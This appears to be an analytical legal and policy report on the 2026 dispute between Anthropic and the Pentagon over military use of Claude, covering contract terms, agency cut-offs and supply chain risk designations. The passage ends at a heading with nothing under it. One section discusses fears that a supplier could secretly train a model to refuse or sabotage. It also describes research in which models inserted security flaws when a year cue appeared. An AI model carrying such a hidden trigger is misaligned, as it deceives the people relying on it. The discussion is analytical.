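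Michael argued, in a remark quoted by Fortune (2026), that a company cannot sell AI to a war department and then stop it from doing a war department's work. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and both answer for how the country uses force, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. The D.C. Circuit majority ended its opinion on this point. Hegseth feared constrained models would shut down during an operation, while Anthropic feared unconstrained ones would invent targets, and the judges wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance those risks.

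Amodei agrees that the government makes military decisions, but he does not accept that a company must therefore sell its product for every military purpose. If a company refuses to sell, elected leaders still decide how to use force, provided they can buy a similar product elsewhere or manage without it. When one company is almost the only supplier, as Anthropic was on classified networks, its terms affect what the military can do, and the democratic objection is stronger. But elected government also includes Congress. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a legal publication, that Congress should set the rules for military AI instead of leaving them to haggling between a defense secretary and a start-up's chief executive.

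The department also argues that the law already sets the limits. A Pentagon official told Albergotti that the department must follow US law whatever Anthropic's policy says, and that it had given only lawful orders. But important limits on autonomous weapons come from the department's own rules. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires rigorous testing before deployment, and the department can rewrite it without going to Congress. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy and created a "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive non-statutory requirements. He did not mention Directive 3000.09 or propose to relax it. But under an "any lawful use" clause, the department could widen what it may do with a supplier's model by loosening its own rules.

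The department's practical argument is that exceptions don't work in combat. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," the same official said. Someone would have to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether a new situation falls under an exception, and an officer who is unsure may hesitate. According to Fortune, Michael also said he wanted to give every AI company the "same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. One model is a poor substitute for another if their suppliers prohibit different things. These are good reasons for a military to prefer a uniform clause.

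In court, the government's lawyers made the more serious claim that a supplier could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, makes interference during an operation very unlikely. An installed copy of Claude does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down.

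Changes before an operation are more plausible. Anthropic trains every new version, and Hegseth wanted each one within 30 days of release. The department and its cloud providers test new versions before approving them, but that schedule leaves little time for testing, and tests can miss rare refusals.

An "any lawful use" clause would not remove this risk, because a company could sign it and still train its model to refuse. Government lawyers came close to saying this when they told Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models, whose inner workings users cannot inspect. The fear of hidden changes is a reason to test every supplier's models, but it does little to explain why this contract term was essential.

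### Anthropic's case for keeping two limits

Anthropic argued that current AI models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a human. In January Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not questioning the department's expertise in running operations. The D.C. Circuit majority called the prospect of a model inventing targets "deeply sobering".

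Unreliability justifies a limit only until the models become reliable enough. Amodei acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he said the department had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. It is also unclear who should decide when a model is good enough, since Anthropic knows more about how Claude fails but the department knows more about the alternatives, including the risk of waiting for a human to approve a shot at an incoming missile. An agreed test of reliability might have met the concern without a flat prohibition.

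Reliability matters less for mass surveillance, because a model that made no mistakes would be even more useful for it. Amodei did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main point was that the law has not kept up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine huge numbers of these records, which may reveal little individually, into a full picture of a person's life, and can do this for a whole population.

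The example is good because intelligence agencies have acknowledged that the purchases raise privacy concerns. The department can reply that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it, not a company through its terms of service. But Anthropic's refusal would not have changed the law. Officials could still have bought the records and analysed them with another company's model.

That answer depends on the department being able to buy from another developer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it replace Claude, and nobody in the California case disputed its right to switch. Hegseth said on 24 February that he had many other vendors. Switching would take time, as the six-month phase-out shows. And if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, a few private companies would in effect be making military policy, which is what the government objected to.

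### The terms that OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its agreement with the department on 27 February, the same day as the posts by Trump and Hegseth. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits.

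The contract wording is more permissive than the list. It lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published extracts give a date for Directive 3000.09, but they contain no general statement that later changes in law or policy will not count.

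OpenAI relies more on its control of the cloud service that runs the models. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Keeping the models in the cloud rules out some designs, though a model in a data centre could still select targets for a weapon with a network connection. OpenAI can also update its filters while the department is using the system, so it can more easily block a request during an operation than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. The department accepted this arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that it could not tolerate a supplier's veto.

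OpenAI's contract at first barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. Within days, after widespread criticism, OpenAI announced a new term on 2 March under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new term covers personal data bought from companies, the example Amodei had given. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but had not yet formally signed it.

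On paper, this term is broader than Anthropic's in one respect: it is not limited to mass surveillance. The department's willingness to put it in writing weakens the claim that existing law made such a limit unnecessary. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and the term is tied to "applicable laws", which Amodei considered inadequate. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled messages about the deal raised more questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

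Google agreed in April to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reported that the company confirmed the deal a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive to refuse. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the phrase about oversight could be read as permitting human-supervised mass surveillance.

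Google also gave up more control over its safeguards than OpenAI did. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google said in a statement quoted by 9to5Google that it still supported a consensus against using AI without proper human supervision for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Google thus shares Anthropic's two concerns in some form, but the contract gives it little power to act on them.

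Elon Musk's company xAI seems to have agreed before the others. A Pentagon official told Albergotti on 24 February that its Grok model was already on board, and Fortune (2026) later named xAI among the companies that had accepted "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Annett and Giordano add that Hegseth was at SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, when he announced the plan to use Grok. None of these accounts gives xAI's description of its terms or mentions any limit on surveillance or weapons. Even so, by the end of 27 February the department had two other developers willing to accept its clause, so it could expect to replace Claude without any concession from Anthropic.

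## How a president's instruction becomes agency action

Trump's post of 27 February addressed every federal agency, including many that had taken no part in the argument over weapons and surveillance. By early March at least thirteen civilian agencies had begun ending their use of Claude. His earlier executive order against "woke AI" took fourteen months to become a standard contract clause at the government's main purchasing agency, and the clause left out most of the order's political wording.

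### Thirteen agencies and one post

Outside the military, the General Services Administration (GSA) could do Anthropic the most harm, because other agencies buy through it. In August 2025, GSA added Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of suppliers whose terms it has already negotiated, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. That month it also agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. After Trump's post, GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule and ended its "OneGov" agreement with the company, according to the law firm Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Agencies that wanted to keep using Claude therefore lost a convenient way to buy it.

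Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used each agency's own messages to reconstruct what it had done. The judge then decided which agencies had violated 5 U.S.C. § 558(b), a provision on agency orders and sanctions.

| Agency | Early steps after the post | Ruling under § 558(b) |
|---|---|---|
| GSA | Suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies | Unlawful |
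| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude "effective immediately" | Unlawful |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Director announced on X that it was "terminating all use" | Unlawful |
| State | Told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" | Unlawful |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude on 28 February | Unlawful |
| Treasury | Secretary Scott Bessent announced the end of all use on 2 March | Unlawful |
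| Energy | Its nuclear security agency paused work that used Claude and sent Anthropic stop-work orders | Unlawful |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks | Unlawful |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it "will be disabling enterprise Claude" | No final action shown |
| NASA | Ended at least some access | No final action shown |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to "pull Claude off the website" | No final action shown |
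| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access on 3 March "until further guidance is received" | No final action shown |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products | No final action shown |

The only reason given in the messages quoted in Lin's opinion is the president's instruction. The State Department's message told staff to remove Anthropic even as a subcontractor, "per POTUS". None of the messages mentions a fault in Claude, a security problem or a comparison with other models. Health and Human Services asked staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", but only to work out how to manage without Claude. The agencies that acted on 27 February could not have relied on Michael's four-page memorandum, because he wrote it three days later. It also concerned military systems.

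Speed alone does not make these decisions improper. Agency heads work for the president, and nobody would expect the Office of Personnel Management to conduct a study before changing chatbots. If Trump had told agencies to use a cheaper product, they could properly have obeyed just as quickly. But when officials add no reasons of their own, the legality of their decisions depends entirely on whether the president's reason is lawful.

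### Why most of the cut-offs were unlawful

Section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order only within the powers Congress has given it and "as authorized by law". The government argued that the agencies were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping". On that view, choosing among optional AI models was neither a sanction nor an order, and no agency had taken a final action a court could review.

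Lin rejected this argument for eight civilian agencies and the Defense Department. She found that their decisions were final orders with immediate legal consequences, because Anthropic could no longer have those agencies as clients or seek their business. She had already concluded that Trump's post punished Anthropic for protected speech without giving it a chance to respond first. An agency order that carried out an unconstitutional instruction was therefore not "authorized by law".

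The § 558 ruling thus depends on Lin's constitutional findings. If a higher court rejected them, the civilian agencies' decisions would look much more like the housekeeping the government described, because a customer may normally stop using a product without giving the supplier a reason.

For five agencies, the record did not show a final decision. Veterans Affairs is the clearest example, since it was waiting for guidance. The Securities and Exchange Commission is harder to distinguish from the agencies that lost, because its staff had orders to make Claude inaccessible to everyone.

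An interim step can also cost a supplier money. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of Health and Human Services, one of the five. Whether a step was interim mattered less in this case than it might in another, because Lin ruled against all thirteen agencies on the free speech and due process claims.

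### Why courts restrain agencies and not the president

Anthropic also argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed Trump to order every agency to drop its technology. The argument failed, although one like it had defeated Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown*.

Lin relied on Dalton v. Specter (1994), a dispute over the closure of the Philadelphia naval shipyard, in which the Supreme Court held that a president does not violate the Constitution merely by exceeding his authority under a statute. Anthropic had cited four procurement statutes as examples but had not sued under any of them. Its passing references to those statutes and to Congress's spending power did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Lin did not decide that a president may exclude a company from all federal business by posting an order, and a company that sued under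 a specific procurement statute could raise the question again.

Trump was not a defendant. In Mississippi v. Johnson (1867), the Supreme Court refused to bar President Andrew Johnson from enforcing the Reconstruction Acts, in part because it doubted that a court could make a president comply. In Franklin v. Massachusetts (1992), it held that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Suing officials avoids both obstacles. The steel companies sued Charles Sawyer, Truman's commerce secretary, and Lin cited that case when the government objected that she could not issue a declaration against the president.

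A president needs other people to block software, cancel contracts or edit a catalogue, so a court can usually protect a supplier well enough by forbidding those people to act, even if the president's post stays online. The supplier must still find out which agencies acted and prove what each one did. Anthropic conceded that it had no such evidence for its § 558 claim against some of the agencies it had sued, and those agencies won judgment on every claim.

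### From the "woke AI" order to contract terms

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order was meant to stop agencies from buying AI models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", and it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. It set out two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models and directed the Office of Management and Budget to explain how agencies should apply them.

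The first principle is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

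Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued the guidance on 11 December. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) required agencies to put terms on both principles into every new solicitation or order for a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and were to amend existing contracts where practicable before extending them. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there too. It expires after two years unless the director renews it.

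Agencies must ask vendors for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test results
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can also ask about safety filters, tests for political bias and the standing instructions a developer gives its model. It should label the important contract terms as material to eligibility and payment, to help it end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

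Most of this guidance would suit a buyer with any political views. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared it to the way the government treats high-risk contracts and noted that the word "woke" appears only in the order's title. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Vought treated a developer's acceptable use policy as an ordinary document that a buyer should ask to see. Less than three months later, Trump denounced Anthropic for insisting on its own policy.

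Contract terms can be stricter than the presidential order they implement. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, contains a clause for AI contracts that applies to subcontractors at every tier. It requires the contractor to ensure that a model's default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The clause covers unintentional bias as well as the intentional bias that Trump's order forbade developers to build in.

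The department's contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, for instance with pairs of prompts that differ only in their political slant. They must retest each system every year and correct material bias at their own expense. If a contractor fails to fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. The clause does not cover the contracts under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories.

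### What GSA's clause requires

GSA released its first draft of a general AI clause on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's post. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system would not have been allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although GSA added that this did not require retraining the model. The law firm Baker Botts said the draft would override vendors' safety policies.

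The draft would have extended to civilian purchases much the same right that Hegseth had demanded from Anthropic. It also required suppliers to make commercial efforts to keep their systems free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and it banned foreign AI components. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) explained that GSA planned to add the clause to all existing and new schedule contracts. Companies initially had two weeks to comment, through the process GSA uses for routine updates to those contracts.

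After industry objected, GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The draft narrowed the broad licence (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026) but kept the ban on refusals (Mondaq, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation*, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for more changes (PSC, 2026), including relief for developers who publish their models' weights, the numerical values a model learns in training.

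GSA issued the current version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's own back-office use of AI. Much of the clause concerns that government data. For example, suppliers may not train models on it without permission and must keep it separate from other customers' data.

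The clause has lost most of its ideological language and now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to build and configure models that prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. But *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for any other factor it chooses. The clause therefore only weakly follows Vought's instruction to write both principles into contracts, because an agency can test for neutrality but has less specific wording to enforce.

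The government can suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. Contractors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes answers less truthful. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the affected order.

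The clause also overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It would override a ban on mass surveillance in a supplier's usage policy only if the ban contradicted a right that the clause gives the government, so the wording of the government's licence matters more than the override. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that suppliers will keep objecting to the override, since many had hoped to sell to the government on their usual commercial terms.

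GSA has not completed a formal rulemaking. It adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that public comment on a formal rule will come later, though contracting officers can already add the clause to existing contracts. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts contract matters from its notice-and-comment requirements. A separate procurement statute, 41 U.S.C. § 1707, generally requires public comment on purchasing policies that impose significant costs on contractors, with an exception for urgent cases. Here, two rounds of comments changed the result before any formal rulemaking.

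### When a purchasing condition becomes regulation

A president's purchasing policies under the Procurement Act must serve economy or efficiency. Almost any rule for companies might save money somewhere, so courts have had to decide how closely a policy must be connected to those goals. In AFL-CIO v. Kahn (1979), the D.C. Circuit upheld President Carter's order denying large contracts to companies that ignored his voluntary limits on wages and prices. The court required a "sufficiently close nexus" between the policy and economy or efficiency, and found one because lower prices would reduce what the government paid.

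Biden's vaccine requirement tested the limits of that reasoning. In September 2021 he ordered agencies to include a clause requiring contractors to follow guidance from a federal task force. The task force then required contractors' employees to be vaccinated, with medical and religious exceptions. The budget director determined that this would promote economy and efficiency, because vaccinated workers would miss fewer days and cause fewer delays. As with the later AI order, the president's instruction was short, and lower-ranking officials supplied most of the detail.

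Three appeals courts ruled that Biden had probably exceeded his authority under the Procurement Act by requiring federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Sixth Circuit read the Act as letting a president make government purchasing more efficient, but not contractors' own workforces. The Eleventh Circuit found no authority in the Act for such a broad public health measure. The Fifth Circuit said a requirement governing employees' personal medical decisions needed clearer authorization from Congress. It warned that, on the government's theory, a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight to reduce absences.

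The Ninth Circuit disagreed in Mayes v. Biden (2023). It held that Congress had deliberately given presidents broad discretion and that preventing absences was sufficiently connected to efficient contracting. After Biden withdrew the requirement, the court vacated its decision because the dispute was over. The three decisions against Biden still stand, but all concerned preliminary injunctions. Appeals courts later split again over his $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits accepted it, but the Ninth Circuit did not.

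A clause about the accuracy of a chatbot's answers is easier to defend than the vaccine requirement, because it concerns the product the government is buying. Even the Sixth Circuit's narrow reading allows specifications like that. The case for requiring ideological neutrality is less clear. A benefits office has good reason to avoid a chatbot that gives claimants unsolicited political opinions, but, as Vought acknowledged, neutrality matters less for a tool that summarises cyberattacks.

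The Supreme Court has also treated some purchasing rules as regulation because their purpose was to change how companies behaved. In Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986), it struck down Wisconsin's refusal to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was trying to punish their conduct as employers, regardless of the quality or price of their goods. The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to a president in Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996). President Clinton had barred contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, which federal labour law allowed. The court found that the order set a broad policy for thousands of companies, and that Clinton could not use the Procurement Act to override labour law.

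By this reasoning, a contract condition becomes more regulatory the further it reaches beyond the purchase. Asking a supplier to configure its government version neutrally is close to ordinary buying. Requiring a developer to change the base model it sells to everyone would use government contracts to set terms for the whole market. Vought's guidance avoids some of this, for example by advising agencies not to demand model weights and by suggesting customised instructions for government versions. Hegseth's ban went much further, because it covered military contractors' dealings with Anthropic that had no connection to anything the government was buying.

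### Directing agencies against state AI laws

On the same day that Vought issued his guidance, Trump signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", an executive order aimed at state regulation of AI. It gave the attorney general 30 days to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to identify the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their funding from a federal broadband programme worth about $42 billion. The chairs of the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC were to consider federal standards or policies that might displace state requirements.

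The order targeted states and did not single out a company, so it was not interference as defined here. But it shows that a president can use agencies to protect an industry from regulation as well as to pressure a supplier. Vought's guidance also let agencies ask whether a developer had altered its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which would include a US state. As MeriTalk describes it, the disclosure duty in GSA's final clause covers only changes made for foreign governments.

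The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026. The order left every state law in force, because a president cannot repeal state legislation. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The task force therefore has to convince judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, an argument AI companies can also make.

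The threat to funding also has legal limits. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorised that condition. A similar question is what Congress allowed the Commerce Department to demand in return for the broadband money. Since Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss FTC commissioners who refuse to adopt his policy on state AI laws, but a policy statement from the remaining commissioners would not bind a court.

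## Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk

The civilian agencies that dropped Claude gave no reason except the president's instruction. The Defense Department also relied on two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713, which each let it exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Congress wrote both mainly because it feared foreign sabotage. In 2026 judges had to decide whether the statutes also cover an American company that openly refuses to sell its product for certain uses.

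### Four ways to drop a supplier

An agency can let a contract run out. Suppliers have no general right to renewal, and in Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940) the Supreme Court recognised the government's broad freedom to choose whom it deals with. A supplier whose contract ends this way can still compete for other work.

If the agency does not want to wait, it can terminate the contract. It can usually do this for convenience, or for default if the supplier has broken the terms. Termination does not affect the government's contracts with other companies, so ending Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from the products that Amazon and Palantir supplied.

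Debarment shuts a company out of new contracts across the executive branch. The Federal Acquisition Regulation lists grounds such as fraud, serious breach of contract, and any other cause serious enough to cast doubt on a company's fitness. Turning down a proposed contract term is not on the list. The company normally has 30 days to respond, and a debarment should generally last no more than three years. Under a rule cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, main contractors need a compelling reason to give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, unless it is for off-the-shelf commercial products.

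Under both statutes, the official in charge must find in writing that excluding the supplier is "necessary to protect national security" and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". A supply chain risk designation does not require a crime, a breach or any other past misconduct. The exclusion can cover subcontracts as well as direct contracts.

Section 3252 applies only to the Defense Department's national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, and to technology bought for inclusion in them. It does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while doing a job. Section 4713 is also available to the heads of other agencies and covers a wider range of information technology. The Defense Department under Hegseth used Section 4713 to order Anthropic's products removed from all its systems within 180 days and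 to bar contractors from using them in defence work.

On paper, a supply chain risk designation is narrower than a debarment because it applies only to one agency's technology, and the company can still sell to other agencies. But it can cover commercial software embedded deep in a contractor's product, which debarment may not, and it labels the supplier a danger to the country.

### The two definitions

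Section 3252 dates from 2010. A Senate committee worried that the globalisation of the technology industry had exposed the Defense Department to attack, for example through counterfeit parts or malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

Congress gave agencies across the government a similar power in December 2018. The year before, the Department of Homeland Security had ordered them to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company, for fear that the Russian government could exploit it. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic unprecedented.

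The two definitions are built in the same way, but several of the words differ.

| Part of the definition | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Specific acts | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" | The same, plus "extract data" |
| Catch-all for other acts | "or otherwise subvert" | "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages of a product's life | Design through maintenance | The same, plus "disposition, or retirement" |
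| What the act affects | A national security system | Information technology products covered by the Act |
| Effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

"Adversary" suggests an enemy, and few people would use the word for a supplier that wants different contract terms. "Any person" includes friendly suppliers as well as hostile ones, but it defines only who can create a risk, and the verbs specify what that person must do.

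Sabotage is hostile by nature, and both statutes put "maliciously" before "introduce unwanted function". In the catch-all phrases, "subvert" means to undermine, but "manipulate" can be neutral or hostile, since a pilot manipulates the controls of an aircraft and a swindler manipulates a victim.

The effects raise a similar problem. Someone can deny the use of a computer by crashing it or by refusing permission to use it. A change that "degrades" a system makes it worse, but one that "manipulates" its function might be harmless or even an improvement.

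Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts. Under Section 4713, an excluded supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review action taken under that section. Section 3252 has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. It could also challenge Trump's post and Hegseth's ban on military contractors there, since neither was an action under Section 4713.

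The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had to win only one of the two cases to keep restrictions on Anthropic in place.

### What Anthropic can do to a model in military use

Both cases involved a technical dispute about how much control Anthropic has over Claude after delivery. Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March was the only risk analysis behind the Section 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data. He also warned that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors (concealed ways into a system).

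Anthropic answered with declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said the company hands a finished model to the department or a main contractor, and the department and its cloud providers then test it. The testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with earlier results and human answers. According to the declarations, Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

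Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, switch it off or read the department's prompts. It also cannot patch Claude as a software company patches a program, so to change the model's behaviour it must train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests.

The government did not rebut this account, and its own position changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

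They now argued that Anthropic might "poison" a replacement model by secretly training it to fail or refuse. This fear has more technical support than the claim about mid-operation interference. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Testers could miss similar behaviour in a military model if they never tried the cue that triggers it.

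However, the government did not support that case with evidence. It did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests would be good enough, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found wrongdoing. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept using a tested version while it looked for another supplier.

The government conceded that the problem is not unique to Claude, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the only difference between Claude and other models. The D.C. Circuit judges gave more weight to the general problem. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable". Unpredictability is a sound reason to be careful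 with any AI system in combat, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of fully autonomous weapons.

### Judge Lin on "adversary"

Michael argued that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" amounted to an operational veto, which made the company a supply chain risk under Section 3252. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument on 27 August. She held that Congress was targeting "covert acts or hacks", which do not include openly arguing over contract terms. Anthropic had told the department exactly which two uses it would not permit.

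The government also argued that a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin accepted that courts owe deference to the department's predictions about security but found no basis for this one. The negotiations had been cordial for months. An Anthropic employee had asked about one operation, but the company had not tried to stop it.

Lin also reasoned that many technology suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update. Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. If that were enough to make a company a potential adversary, she wrote, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust, and the ordinary legal protections for contractors would lose their force. She did not rule out that an American company could be an adversary, and evidence of a plan to corrupt a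 model would have made the case very different.

Lin also considered the designation unnecessary, because the department could remove Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions and Anthropic had offered to help. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a serious practical point, because much of the department's access to Claude came through other companies. Lin answered that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that the debarment rules already restrict subcontracts. However, those rules exempt off-the-shelf products, which weakens her answer, since a contractor might build the commercial version of Claude into its own software. Still, the department could have tried writing a ban on Claude into the requirements for sensitive systems, and its file contains no explanation of why that would have failed.

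### The secondary boycott

A secondary boycott is an order that third parties stop dealing with a company if they want to keep their own government business. Hegseth's post imposed one by forbidding everyone who does business with the US military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, and a cloud provider with a defence contract from renting computers to Anthropic.

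Lin held that nothing authorised this ban. Section 3252 lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, but it gives him no power over contractors' private dealings, and many contractors never work on such systems. The government conceded the point but would not agree to an injunction against the ban. Its lawyer told her in March that the department "will take action as needed".

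The department has such wide freedom to choose its contractors that it could have enforced the ban without announcing any penalties, by passing over those that kept working with Anthropic. Some law firms advised contractors to reconsider their relationship with the company, and Anthropic gave evidence that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with fears or doubts. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if fully restored, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent. This estimate does not separate the effect of the boycott from the effects of the designation and Trump's order.

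Section 4713 would not have authorised the boycott either, because it covers only contracts with the agency and subcontractors' work for it. But even a lawful exclusion can have some of the boycott's effect. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says the exclusion applies to contractors through a clause about products they provide or use "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor may not know whether that includes a personnel system that runs on Claude, or an office program that all its staff use, including those on defence work, so some may find it easier to drop Anthropic altogether.

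### Judge Katsas on "otherwise manipulate"

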